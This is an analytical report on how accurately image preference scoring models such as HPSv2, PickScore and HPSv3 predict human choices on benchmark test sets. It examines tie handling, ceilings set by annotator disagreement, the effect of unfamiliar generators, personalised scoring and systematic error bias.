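Later figures on the same test may not be comparable with the original ones. Ma and colleagues list 72.8 for HPSv3 beside the original 70.5 for PickScore, but they do not state how they treated ties. If they left ties out, guessing would score 50 on their version of the test, and the two figures would be on different scales.

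### What counts as correct on HPD v2

The 153,000 choices reported for the HPD v2 test set count each annotator's judgment separately. The set has 300 groups of nine images and 100 groups of ten, which together contain 15,300 different pairs, and ten people judged each pair.

The project's code repository, *HPS v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), lists the accuracy of several scoring models on this set and on a newer one. The newer set has images from ten better generators, including two early versions of Stable Diffusion XL.

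| | HPD v2 test (%) | Newer test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 83.3 | 73.2 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 67.8 |
| HPS | 77.6 | 66.8 |
| Aesthetics predictor | 76.8 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 74.0 | 67.4 |

Unmodified CLIP scores 65.1 on the HPD v2 test according to Ma and colleagues, which puts it last among these models.

HPSv2 leads PickScore by 3.5 points on the HPD v2 test and by 5.4 points on the newer test. Tuning HPSv2's settings on the HPD v2 test may have added to its lead there, but it can't explain the lead on the newer test, which includes generators that the developers added to their benchmark only after publishing HPSv2. HPSv2 still has an advantage there, because the newer test was annotated with the same method as HPSv2's training data.

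A model's highest possible accuracy depends on whether its answers are compared with individual annotators' choices or with the majority choice. If annotators split 70 to 30 on a pair of images, a model that picks the more popular image matches 70 percent of the individual choices but scores 100 percent against the majority.

The published test file points to the combined view. Its main label for each group is a single ranking, which Wu and colleagues describe as the averaged result. They added the individual annotators' rankings to the file in August 2023, after the first release. The 83.3 percent is therefore most likely agreement with the average of ten people, whereas Pick-a-Pic's 70.5 percent is agreement with one person each time. Averaging removes much of the noise from individual taste, so HPD v2 figures should be higher even for a model that makes just as many real mistakes. (A single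 annotator reaches 78.1 percent on this test.)

An averaged ranking is close to a majority label but can differ from it. Suppose six annotators rank image A one position above image B, and the other four rank A four positions below B. Most of the annotators prefer A, but its average rank is one position lower than B's. A scoring model that predicted the majority's choice would be marked wrong. Such cases are probably uncommon and should arise mainly with images that divide people.

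Sampling error is harder to work out here than on Pick-a-Pic. If the 15,300 pairs were independent, the standard error of HPSv2's accuracy would be 0.3 points. But each prompt supplies 36 or 45 pairs, and one unusually bad image can determine the result of eight or nine of them. Treating each prompt's pairs as a single yes-or-no result would raise the standard error to 1.9 points. The true standard error lies between these two figures, so differences of a point or less between models on this test deserve little weight.

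### Easy pairs and close pairs

The aesthetics predictor's results show how much accuracy depends on the images in the test set. The predictor, which scores images without using the prompt, does no better than guessing on Pick-a-Pic, but it reaches 76.8 percent on the HPD v2 test and beats ImageReward there.

The HPD v2 test mixes images from generators of very different quality, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and older systems such as GLIDE and LAFITE, which score lowest of the 22 generators on the HPSv2 benchmark. When one image is blurred or malformed and the other is clean, a model can often pick the preferred image without using the prompt. When Wu and colleagues used only good generators, the aesthetics predictor's accuracy fell by 19 points to 57.8%, PickScore's by 12 points and ImageReward's by less than 7.

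Pick-a-Pic's pairs are closer in this sense. The images came from a few generators of similar age, and the app kept the winner of each comparison on screen to be compared with the next image, so a user's later choices tended to involve an image that had already won at least once. Pairs from a single modern generator are also close, so PickScore's 79.8 percent on the HPD v2 test would be an optimistic estimate of its accuracy for a developer who plans to label such pairs.

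### Ranking generators

Developers often use scoring models to rank generators, and here the reported figures are correlations. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings of the same $n$ items:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $D_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. Ma and colleagues ranked generators by the preferences of human annotators and again by each scoring model. The correlation was 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.81 for PickScore. ImageReward reached 0.77, the aesthetics predictor 0.76, and CLIP only 0.30.

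These numbers are based on few generators. Ma and colleagues also report Kendall's correlation, the share of generator pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. HPSv3's value is 0.8222, or 37/45, which is what ten generators would give if the rankings agreed on 41 of the 45 pairs and disagreed on 4. With so few generators, moving one by a few places in a ranking can change the order of the best scoring models.

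A correlation of 0.94 doesn't mean that 94 percent of labels are right. On pairs from HPDv3, HPSv3's accuracy is 76.9 percent. Generator rankings come out better because they average over many images. Suppose that people like generator A better than generator B, and that across prompts the scoring model gives A's image an average lead of $m$. On a single prompt the lead varies around this average with a standard deviation of $s$. The chance that the model ranks the two generators correctly after $n$ independent prompts is roughly

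$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,m}{s}\right).$$

If $m/s$ is 0.25, the model scores A's image higher than B's on 60 percent of prompts, which would be poor accuracy for labelling. Over 100 prompts, it still has a 99.4 percent chance of ranking A above B, and Ma and colleagues' benchmark has 12,000 prompts.

Only random errors cancel this way. If the scoring model has a bias $b$ against A's style, $m + b$ replaces $m$ in the formula. When the bias is larger than A's real lead, the sum is negative, and adding prompts makes the wrong ranking more likely.

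Kirstain and colleagues compared PickScore with FID, an older measure of how closely the overall statistics of a set of images match those of real photographs. They generated images for 100 photo captions with three generators, each at three guidance scales (a setting for how strongly the prompt steers the image), and asked human experts to rank the results. PickScore's correlation with the experts was 0.917, while FID's was −0.900, meaning that FID ranked the generators in nearly the opposite order. Kirstain and colleagues suspect the guidance scale was the cause. High settings give vivid images, which people usually like but which differ more from ordinary photographs.

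They also compared scoring models on about 14,000 choices by Pick-a-Pic users, covering 45 combinations of generator and guidance scale. They calculated an Elo rating for each combination, using a system from chess in which a win against a stronger opponent counts for more, and then recalculated the ratings with each model's predictions in place of the users' choices. PickScore's ratings had a correlation of 0.790 with the users', HPS's 0.670, ImageReward's 0.492 and CLIP-H's 0.313. ImageReward and CLIP-H are almost level in accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test, at 61.1 and 60.8 percent, but far apart in correlation. HPSv2 and PickScore are also close in accuracy on Ma and colleagues' data, at 65.3 and 65.6 percent, while their correlations are 0.87 and 0.81. Such differences can arise because two models that misjudge the same number of pairs may differ in how consistently their mistakes favour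 particular generators.

Kirstain and colleagues also report win rates. For each of 100 prompts, they had PickScore, CLIP-H and the aesthetics predictor each choose the best of 100 images. Human judges preferred PickScore's choice to CLIP-H's 71.3 percent of the time and to the aesthetics predictor's 85.1 percent of the time, with standard errors of about 4 percentage points. The comparisons included only each model's top-rated images, so the win rates do not measure how often PickScore labels an ordinary pair correctly.

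For a developer who wants preference pairs for DPO, accuracy on individual pairs is the relevant measure, because each machine label enters the training data separately and its error is not averaged out across prompts. The two images in a pair may also come from the same generator, and then a scoring model's ability to tell good generators from bad ones doesn't help.

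## How much of the error comes from human disagreement?

When two people choose different images from the same pair, a scoring model can match at most one of them, so human disagreement limits its accuracy. The *accuracy ceiling* is the highest accuracy a scoring model can be expected to reach on a given set of human labels. Researchers can estimate it from *inter-annotator agreement*, the chance that two people asked separately choose the same image from a pair. The ceiling is usually higher than this agreement, so a model can match people's choices more often than people match each other's.

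### The ceiling for a single pair

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer image A to image B. A scoring model always gives the same answer for the same pair. If it picks A, it matches a randomly chosen person with probability $p$, and if it picks B, with probability $1-p$. So its expected accuracy on that pair is at most $\max(p, 1-p)$.

If two people each independently choose A with probability $p$, they both choose A with probability $p^2$ and both choose B with probability $(1-p)^2$. They therefore agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

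| Share preferring A (%) | Ceiling for a model (%) | Agreement between two people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 52 |
| 70 | 70 | 58 |
| 80 | 80 | 68 |
| 90 | 90 | 82 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When 80 percent of people prefer the same image in a pair, the best possible model agrees with a random person 80 percent of the time, while a second random person agrees with the first only 68 percent of the time. The model does better because it always picks the popular image, while the second person picks their own favourite, which is the unpopular image a fifth of the time. A result like PickScore's lead over human experts therefore doesn't require superhuman judgement. A person who tried to guess the popular choice, instead of naming a favourite, could also reach 80 percent.

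### From agreement to a ceiling

A test set contains many pairs with different values of $p$, but its developers usually publish only the average agreement. From that average, we can calculate only a range for the ceiling.

Let $d = |2p-1|$ be the majority's lead on a pair. An 80–20 split has a lead of 0.6. For one pair, the ceiling equals $(1+d)/2$ and the agreement equals $(1+d^2)/2$. Averaging over all pairs in the test set gives

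$$C = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d]}{2}, \qquad A = \frac{1 + \mathbb{E}[d^2]}{2},$$

where $C$ is the ceiling, $A$ is the agreement and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs. The lead is never greater than 1, so $d^2$ is never greater than $d$, and $C$ is at least $A$. The average of $d$ also can't exceed the square root of the average of $d^2$, because otherwise the variance of $d$ would be negative. Since $\mathbb{E}[d^2] = 2A - 1$, the result is

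$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling is at the bottom of this range if each pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and at the top if every pair divides people in the same ratio.

The derivation assumes that annotators answer independently and come from the same population as the people who supply the test labels. It also leaves out ties, so it doesn't apply directly to Pick-a-Pic's scoring rule.

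### The ceiling on HPD v2

Ten people ranked each group of images in the HPD v2 test set, and Wu and colleagues found that two of them agreed on a pair 78.1 percent of the time. At that rate of agreement, the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting one person's choice is between 78.1 and 87.5 percent. It would be 78.1 percent if people were unanimous on 56 percent of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 87.5 percent if every pair divided them 87.5 to 12.5.

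Wu and colleagues also report that one person agrees with the averaged ranking 85.0 percent of the time, which is nearly a direct measurement of the ceiling. If the averaged ranking always matched the majority's choice, a random person would agree with it exactly as often as with the best possible model, because both rates are the average of $\max(p, 1-p)$. The 85.0 percent figure falls within the range, as expected.

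This figure may still be slightly too high. If the average includes each annotator's own ranking, annotators help determine the answer they are compared against. Ten people tossing coins will each match their group's majority 62 percent of the time on average, although the true figure for an evenly split pair is 50 percent. The effect almost disappears on clearer pairs, falling to 0.1 percentage points at an 80–20 split. Averaged ranks can also differ from the majority's choice, which lowers the figure.

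The 83.3 percent accuracy that Wu and colleagues report for HPSv2 almost certainly measures agreement with one combined label per pair, judging by the published test file. The ceiling of about 85 percent applies to individual choices, and the ceiling for combined labels is higher. Human disagreement therefore probably explains less of the model's shortfall than a comparison of 83.3 with 85 would suggest.

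Wu and colleagues list HPSv2's accuracy separately for each pairing of image sources, and these figures are stronger evidence that the test uses one label per pair. For each of nine generators, the test set has 100 pairs that match one of its images with a real photograph, and all nine accuracies are whole percentages. With one label per pair, each pair counts for exactly 1 percent. Ten separate choices per pair would give 1,000 comparisons, and tenths of a percent would appear. Each of the other 36 pairings has 400 pairs, and all of those accuracies fit steps of a quarter of a percent. Weighted by the number of pairs, the 45 figures average 83.3, the published overall accuracy.

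On images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, two people agree 93.1 percent of the time, so a model could match individual choices at most 96.4 percent of the time. HPSv2 reaches 98.8 percent, which would be impossible if its accuracy were measured against individual choices.

### What changes when the labels are averages

A perfect model could score 100 percent against labels that matched the public's majority preference, but a label from only ten people depends partly on chance. On a pair that splits the public 70–30, a panel of ten has about a 90 percent chance of choosing the same image as the public's majority, if a coin toss settles ties. At 60–40 the chance is only 73 percent, and on an evenly split pair no model can predict the panel's label better than a coin toss.

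The highest accuracy a model can reach against a panel therefore depends on how many close pairs the test contains. The table shows two invented mixes of pairs that both roughly reproduce the published figures of 78.1 and 85.0 percent. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the averaged ranking is a majority vote that includes the person being compared with it.

| | Mix 1 (%) | Mix 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
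| Unanimous pairs | 48 | 44 |
| Pairs split 80–20 | 0 | 35 |
| Pairs split 70–30 | 52 | 0 |
| Evenly split pairs | 0 | 21 |
| Agreement between two people | 78.2 | 78.3 |
| One person's agreement with the panel | 85.0 | 85.1 |
| Ceiling against one person | 84.4 | 82.5 |
| Ceiling against the panel | 94.9 | 88.8 |

HPSv2 falls 16.7 points short of 100. Chance in the panel's labels accounts for about 5 of those points in the first mix and about 11 in the second. Disagreement could therefore explain from a third to two thirds of the shortfall on this test, and the published averages aren't enough to narrow that range. The individual rankings in the test file would allow a better estimate, because they show how people split on each pair.

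Ma and colleagues report that HPSv3 reached 85.4 percent on this test, just above the 85.0 percent for one person. HPSv3 therefore predicts the panel's average about as well as a single panel member does. It may still be below the ceiling, because a single member's choice differs from the panel's whenever that member holds the minority view.

### The ceiling depends on the pairs

Agreement averages 78.1 percent but varies widely between pairs. People agree 93.1 percent of the time when one image comes from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, but only 62.1 percent of the time when the images come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2, which are similar in quality. The formula gives an accuracy ceiling between 93.1 and 96.4 percent for the first pairing and between 62.1 and 74.6 percent for the second. A scoring model that matches individual choices 74 percent of the time would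 be far below the ceiling for the first pairing but near the top of the range for the second.

These differences also lower the upper limit for the whole test set. The limit of 87.5 assumes that people disagree equally often on every pair, which is false. Applying the formula to each of the 45 pairings separately and averaging the results gives 86.7.

The better image sources matter most to developers, since few still train on output like GLIDE's. In HPD v2, these are Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2, and real photographs from the captioned COCO collection. In the ten pairings among these five sources, people agree with each other 62.1 to 71.0 percent of the time, with an average of about 66 percent. That puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy against individual choices between roughly 66 and 78 percent, well below the range for the full test. Even when comparing Stable Diffusion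 2.0 images with real photographs, people agree only 65.8 percent of the time.

A dataset's developers can raise the ceiling by discarding the pairs that divide people, as Ma and colleagues did for HPDv3 with a cut-off of about 90 percent agreement. If the test pairs went through the same filter, the ceiling against one person's choice is at least about 90 percent, and against the majority label it is close to 100. HPSv3's accuracy on HPDv3 is 76.9 percent. Disagreement could therefore explain up to about 10 of the 23 missing points if the test labels are single choices, but very few of them if they are majority labels. (Ma and colleagues also report a "convergence" of 76.5 percent for HPDv3 and 59.9 for HPD v2. This must be a different measure from agreement, which is 78.1 on the HPD v2 test set, so the formula doesn't apply to it.)

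### A figure that doesn't fit

Wu and colleagues also report human agreement on the test for the scoring model ImageReward. One person agrees with another 65.3 percent of the time, but with the "averaged human" only 53.9 percent of the time. Averaging lowers agreement by 11 points on this test, whereas it raised agreement by 7 points on HPD v2.

Independent annotators can't produce this result. If they agree with each other 65.3 percent of the time, one person should match the majority between 65.3 and 77.7 percent of the time. The lower limit also holds for a small panel, whether or not the person belongs to it, because the majority's answer is at least as likely as a single person's to be the popular one and is therefore no harder to match.

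Both numbers come from a table in the paper that introduced *ImageReward*. The table compares judgments by the researchers, the hired annotators, and an "annotator ensemble", whose choice is the image in each pair that most people considered better.

| | Researcher (%) | Annotator (%) | Annotator ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 71.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Annotator | 65.3 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
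| ImageReward | 64.5 | 65.3 | 70.5 |

The other figures for the ensemble fit the theory. Researchers agree with the ensemble 73.4 percent of the time and with single annotators 65.3 percent of the time, and the scoring model also agrees more with the ensemble than with single annotators. Only the annotators' agreement with their own ensemble conflicts with the theory. The table gives that figure a margin of plus or minus 5.8 points, but the margin can't explain the conflict, because the theory's lower limit holds for any fixed set of votes, not only on average.

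One possible explanation is the treatment of pairs without a majority. Suppose there were three annotators and the researchers compared each one with the other two. Those two would disagree on 34.7 percent of pairs, leaving no majority. If every such case counted as a mismatch, expected agreement would be 48 percent, even lower than 53.9. Researchers' agreement with the ensemble would not be lowered in this way, because three votes always produce a majority. This conjecture would fit the pattern in the table, but a misprint is also possible. A later version of *ImageReward* repeats the 53.9.

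Ties further complicate the figures. Annotators sorted four to nine images into five slots, with at most two images per slot. Anyone who ranked nine images had to tie at least four pairs, whatever their preferences, and two annotators could tie different pairs.

Wu and colleagues' table also lists human agreement in the same column as the scoring models' accuracies, although the two were measured on different data. The models were scored on ImageReward's test set, which has 466 prompts and 6,399 comparisons, while the agreement figures come from 778 pairs for 40 other prompts. The test prompts came from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than others did, so the test labels are probably more consistent and the maximum achievable accuracy higher.

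The 53.9 percent figure is therefore useless as an estimate of the ceiling. The 65.3 percent figure is more believable and suggests a ceiling between 65.3 and 77.7 percent, though the test set's actual ceiling may be higher. ImageReward scores 65.1 percent on its test set, and MPS, the best model in Ma and colleagues' comparison, scores 67.5 percent. These models could be close to the ceiling or more than ten points below it.

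### Why people disagree

The ceiling doesn't distinguish between causes of disagreement, but those causes matter to anyone who wants better labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases they can't tell whether different choices reflect noise or different aesthetic standards. Some causes can still be separated, at least roughly.

The clearest cause of disagreement is that the two images are about equally good. Wu and colleagues plotted agreement against the difference in HPSv2 score between generators and found less agreement when the generators were of similar quality. On a close pair, even the same person might answer differently on another day. More annotators would make the majority label for such a pair more certain, but the label would matter less because hardly anyone would mind getting the other image.

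Careless choices also cause disagreement. An annotator who ranks nine images at once should be about equally likely to slip on any of them, so we can use the easy pairs to estimate how common slips could be. If everyone preferred Stable Diffusion 2.0 to GLIDE and all disagreement came from slips, an agreement of 93.1 percent would mean that 3.6 percent of choices were wrong. This is an upper limit for these pairs, because some people may really have preferred GLIDE's image.

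If careless mistakes were equally common throughout the test set, removing them would raise the overall agreement from 78.1 to at most 82.6 percent. Carelessness would then explain no more than about a fifth of the disagreement on HPD v2. The estimate is wrong if annotators take less care over similar images, which is plausible. It also doesn't cover Pick-a-Pic, where volunteers could click quickly to see the next image and the developers could ban only the most obvious offenders.

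The person who wrote the prompt may also have wanted something it doesn't mention. Kirstain and colleagues describe users who start with a possibly incomplete idea and write a prompt that may lack details. Someone who typed "luinia airlines with gold logo on the plane tail" might have been imagining a plane on a runway, and would then reject a better picture of a plane in flight. Neither an outside judge nor a scoring model could infer the reason from the prompt.

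In Pick-a-Pic, this hidden intent influences the label and lowers the maximum accuracy of any model that sees only the prompt and the images. It can't have caused disagreement among HPD v2's annotators, because they judged images made from other people's prompts.

The experts who tried to predict Pick-a-Pic users' choices couldn't see the users' intentions and also differed from them in taste, so it's impossible to tell from the experts' modest accuracy which mattered more. It would help to know how often the experts agreed with one another on the same pairs. If they agreed with each other much more than with the users, the likely reasons would be the users' intentions or a difference in taste between the two groups.

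Finally, people have stable differences in taste, such as whether they like saturated colours. Annotation rules can hide some of these differences. Wu and colleagues told annotators, whatever their own priorities, to rank a more attractive, less distorted image first even if another image matched the prompt better, and to rely on the prompt mainly when the images were similar in appeal. The agreement of 78.1 percent was therefore measured among 57 people, 37 of them aged 25 to 35, working under shared instructions. Agreement among the general public could be lower.

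### Knowing the user

Stable differences in taste are the only cause of disagreement that a scoring model could partly overcome if it knew who was choosing. Suppose people choose image A over image B 70 percent of the time. This could happen because 70 percent of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or because each person wavers and chooses A 70 percent of the time. In both cases, a model that doesn't know the user can be right at most 70 percent of the time. A model that knows the user's taste perfectly could reach 100 percent in the first case but only 70 percent in the second.

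If $p_u$ is the probability that user $u$ chooses A, the two ceilings for a pair are

$$C_{\text{anyone}} = \max\big(\mathbb{E}_u[p_u],\, 1-\mathbb{E}_u[p_u]\big), \qquad C_{\text{known user}} = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\max(p_u,\, 1-p_u)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_u$ is the average over users. The second can't be lower than the first, since a model can always ignore what it knows about the user. The gap between them measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

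Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, trained a scoring model that adapts to individual Pick-a-Pic users. They started with about 512 visual attributes, covering matters such as art style, colour palette and mood. A large vision-language model marked which attributes were present in each of 50,000 images, and a second network compressed the results into 50 dimensions. A scoring model then learned to give each prompt and image $x$ a score on every dimension, written as the vector $s(c,x)$. The personal score for user $u$ is a weighted sum:

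$$r_u(c,x) = \lambda_u^\top s(c,x), \qquad \lambda_u = G + b_u.$$

The weights $G$ are the same for everybody, and $b_u$ records how user $u$ differs. Bai and colleagues fitted the weights to each user's past choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. A penalty keeps $b_u$ small unless the choices support a larger difference, so predictions for a user with few past choices depend mostly on $G$.

The test covered 631 users, with 50 pairs held out for each. The model predicted 77.1 percent of the held-out choices with personal weights, compared with 69.5 percent with one set of weights for everybody. The overall gain was 7.6 points, and gains ranged from 5.5 to 7.9 points across groups of users with different amounts of training data. Using more than 50 dimensions made almost no difference.

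This is good evidence that a sizeable part of the disagreement in Pick-a-Pic can be predicted from a person's earlier choices. But it doesn't measure the gap between the two ceilings, because both models may be below their ceilings. A better general model might exceed 69.5 percent without knowing the user, which would shrink the gain.

The personal ceiling is probably also well above 77.1 percent. Bai and colleagues first tried the weighting method on five artificial users who followed fixed rules and never made a mistake. After 100 training pairs per user, it predicted about 90 percent of their choices, even though five known scores fully determined every choice. Estimating a person's weights from a limited number of choices therefore reduces accuracy even under ideal conditions. Real users are harder to predict because their taste may depend on things that the 50 dimensions don't capture.

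Some of the gain may come from learning what users wanted from particular prompts rather than their lasting taste. Pick-a-Pic users often judged many pairs for one prompt, with the winning image carried over to the next pair. If a user's training and held-out pairs share prompts, the model may learn what the user wanted from those prompts, or even that a certain image tends to win. A test on entirely new prompts would isolate lasting taste. The 631 users each had to supply more than 60 pairs, so they were fairly active and may have had more settled preferences than casual users.

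Bai and colleagues then used the personal scores to steer Stable Diffusion 3.5. They showed GPT-5.5, a general AI model, ten of each user's recorded choices and had it judge the results. It chose the personalised images over the ordinary ones in 63.0 percent of comparisons. PickScore gave the personalised image the higher score in only 47.6 percent, and HPS in 52.0 percent. Because the judge was a model, the 63.0 percent is only indirect evidence of what the users would like. But if the personalised images did suit them better, a developer who labelled these pairs with PickScore would have lost that improvement, because PickScore gives an image the same score for every user.

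## How much of the error comes from the scoring model, and does it grow on unfamiliar images?

Much of the error comes from the scoring models. On the test set of HPDv3, which includes images from recent generators, PickScore matches 65.6 percent of the human labels and HPSv3 matches 76.9 percent. Both were tested against the same labels, so human disagreement can't explain the 11-point gap. Unfamiliar images increase the error, but they account for only about half of the fall in accuracy in the published figures.

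Ma and colleagues list accuracies on the test sets of four projects.

| Scoring model | ImageReward (%) | Pick-a-Pic (%) | HPD v2 (%) | HPDv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| MPS | 67.5 | 63.1 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| Unmodified CLIP | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| Aesthetics predictor | 57.4 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 59.9 |

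The Pick-a-Pic column probably mixes two rules for ties, because the figures for PickScore, CLIP and the aesthetics predictor are the original ones, while the other three come from later tests. HPSv3's lead of 2.3 points over PickScore there is therefore weak evidence that it is more accurate.

The ImageReward column lists PickScore at 61.6 percent, but Wu and colleagues report 62.9 percent on the same test set. The two papers agree on the other five models that both list. The same model should get the same result on the same pairs, so one team may have used a different version of PickScore, prepared the images differently or copied a number wrongly. Differences of about a point in this column are therefore weak evidence that one model is more accurate than another.

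### Unfamiliar images or difficult pairs?

PickScore's accuracy is 14.2 points lower on HPDv3 than on HPD v2, and HPSv2's is 18.0 points lower. HPDv3 has newer generators, but *distribution shift*, the difference between the images a model learned from and the images it has to judge, does not fully explain these drops. Unmodified CLIP loses 16.5 points and the aesthetics predictor 16.9, although neither learned from HPD v2, and HPSv3 loses 8.5 although it learned from both datasets. PickScore also does nine points better on HPD v2, which was new to it, than on Pick-a-Pic's own test set, because HPD v2 has many easy pairs.

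People also labelled the two sets differently. The HPD v2 labels average ten people's rankings of whole groups of images, while HPDv3's annotators compared two images at a time, with instructions to weigh detail and artistry. CLIP's 48.6 percent on HPDv3 is no better than chance, so choosing the image that matches the prompt more closely didn't help there.

A researcher can separate familiarity from difficulty by training copies of one model on different datasets and testing every copy on every test set. Ma and colleagues did this with HPSv3's design to show the value of their own data.

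| Training data | ImageReward (%) | Pick-a-Pic (%) | HPD v2 (%) | HPDv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| HPD v2 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 66.6 |
| HPSv3's full mixture | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

Within a column, the test pairs stay the same and only the training data change. On Pick-a-Pic's test, the copy trained on Pick-a-Pic reaches 70.6 percent, while the copies trained on ImageReward's data or HPD v2 both reach 64.4, so training on the same dataset as the test adds 6.2 points. The same calculation gives a gain of 3.7 points on ImageReward's test and about 2 on HPD v2's.

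Each row shows the same model on different tests. The copy trained on ImageReward's data loses 17.1 points between HPD v2 and HPDv3, and the copy trained on Pick-a-Pic loses 15.3, although both test sets are unfamiliar to both copies. The model trained on the full mixture, for which both sets are familiar, loses 8.5. This suggests that harder pairs and different labelling account for about 8.5 points of each copy's loss. The remaining 7 to 9 points are a rough estimate of how much more HPDv3's unfamiliarity lowers accuracy than HPD v2's does.

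The estimate is rough because the full mixture also contains more pairs, which may improve accuracy on any test. A model trained on a project's data also becomes familiar with more than the images. It learns the annotators' taste and the effect of their instructions, so it could be less accurate on a new group's labels even if the images came from the same generators. HPSv3's 76.9 percent was measured on mostly familiar material, because CogView4 and PixArt-Σ are the only generators in the HPDv3 test set that are missing from the training set.

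### Comparing pairs with equal human agreement

Comparing pairs on which people agree equally often also holds difficulty roughly constant. The pairwise figures that Wu and colleagues give for HPD v2 make this comparison possible. HPSv2 was trained on images from four generators and on real photographs. The test set adds images from five generators that were not in the training data: GLIDE, LAFITE, VQ-Diffusion, FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP.

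| Pairing | HPSv2 had seen the generators | Agreement between two people (%) | HPSv2's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2 | Yes | 62.1 | 67.5 |
| FuseDream and VQ-Diffusion | No | 63.1 | 67.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 | Yes | 65.2 | 72.0 |
| VQ-Diffusion and VQGAN+CLIP | No | 65.3 | 51.5 |

HPSv2 loses no accuracy on the unfamiliar pairing of FuseDream and VQ-Diffusion, but it does hardly better than random guessing on VQ-Diffusion and VQGAN+CLIP. Each accuracy figure comes from 400 pairs and has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance can't explain a 20-point gap.

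Nearly all of the drop in HPSv2's accuracy comes from pairings that include VQGAN+CLIP. In 39 of the 45 pairings of image sources, HPSv2's accuracy is higher than the agreement between two people, as expected of a good model tested against averaged labels. It is lower in the other six, all of which include VQGAN+CLIP. When VQGAN+CLIP is paired with Stable Diffusion 1.4, for instance, two people agree 81.9 percent of the time and HPSv2 is right 70.5 percent of the time.

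A likely reason is that VQGAN+CLIP adjusts an image over hundreds of steps until CLIP gives the image and the prompt a high match score. HPSv2 is a fine-tuned CLIP, so it may still overrate whatever features raised that score. This explanation is incomplete, because FuseDream also optimises its images against CLIP but causes much less trouble.

An unfamiliar generator therefore makes labels worse only if its images have features that the scoring model misjudges. An average over many generators can hide one whose images get almost worthless labels.

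### How much error can a better model remove?

Ma and colleagues also trained scoring models on the same data with different base networks.

| Base network | Loss | ImageReward (%) | Pick-a-Pic (%) | HPD v2 (%) | HPDv3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | Not stated | 62.4 | 63.9 | 82.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | With spreads | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Ordinary | 66.1 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
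| Qwen2-VL-7B | With spreads | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

On HPDv3, the change from CLIP to the 7-billion-parameter network adds 13.4 points, while the loss with spreads adds only 0.6. With both changes, accuracy reaches about 76.9 percent, so the accuracy ceiling on these labels must be at least that high. This holds whether or not the researchers removed divisive pairs from the test set, and they describe no separate filter for the test pairs. PickScore mispredicts 34.4 percent of the HPDv3 labels, and at least 11 of those percentage points are avoidable model error.

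The larger base network explains only part of the improvement. The 7-billion-parameter network trained only on HPD v2 reaches 66.6 percent on HPDv3, barely above HPSv2's 65.3. Trained only on Pick-a-Pic, it reaches 64.9, slightly below PickScore's 65.6. The large network improved much on the old models only when it was trained on the new data, and CLIP trained on that data did no better than the old models.

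The 13.4 points probably overstate the advantage of the larger network, because the CLIP model may also have been trained poorly. Its training data included 350,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, yet it scored 63.9 percent on the Pick-a-Pic test, while PickScore, which uses the same base network, scored 70.5. Different rules for ties could explain part of this difference. But all the runs used the same training settings, and settings that suit a large vision-language model may not suit CLIP.

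The later *HPSv3++* reports 86.7 percent accuracy on HPDv3, which would raise the ceiling further, so about 21 of PickScore's 34 missing points would be model error. That figure is harder to interpret because the last ten points came from letting the score depend on an estimate of how capable the generator is. This was done in a second stage of training, with the vision and language networks frozen. After the first stage, accuracy was 76.5 percent, no better than the original HPSv3.

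HPDv3 pairs images from different generators, so a model could label many pairs correctly by recognising the stronger generator instead of judging the images. One experiment suggests that this does not fully explain the result, because accuracy reached only 77.8 percent when the developers first trained the capability estimator to identify generators and then froze it. The description of the second stage is also inconsistent, since the labelled pairs are new Qwen-Image pairs in the text but HPDv3 pairs in a diagram. Until someone repeats the result, 76.9 percent is the safer lower limit for the accuracy ceiling.

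### Random errors and errors that lean one way

Two scoring models with the same accuracy can produce very different training sets. Suppose people compare 100 pairs, each with one vivid image and one muted image, and prefer the vivid image in 50 of them. If one model makes 30 random errors, 15 in each direction, its labels still favour the vivid image in 50 pairs. If another model makes 30 errors that all favour the vivid image, its labels favour the vivid image in 80 pairs.

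Both models are 70 percent accurate, but the first makes random errors, while the second errs by favouring vivid images more than people do. Labelling more pairs would average out the random errors but not the bias toward vivid images. A developer can detect this bias by splitting the test pairs according to which image people chose. The second model is right on all 50 pairs where people chose the vivid image but on only 20 of the 50 where they chose the muted one.

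This example is close to how HPSv2 behaves. In a study of inpainting, where a generator fills in a missing part of an image, Shen and colleagues found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with bright lighting, vivid colours and complex, richly detailed compositions.

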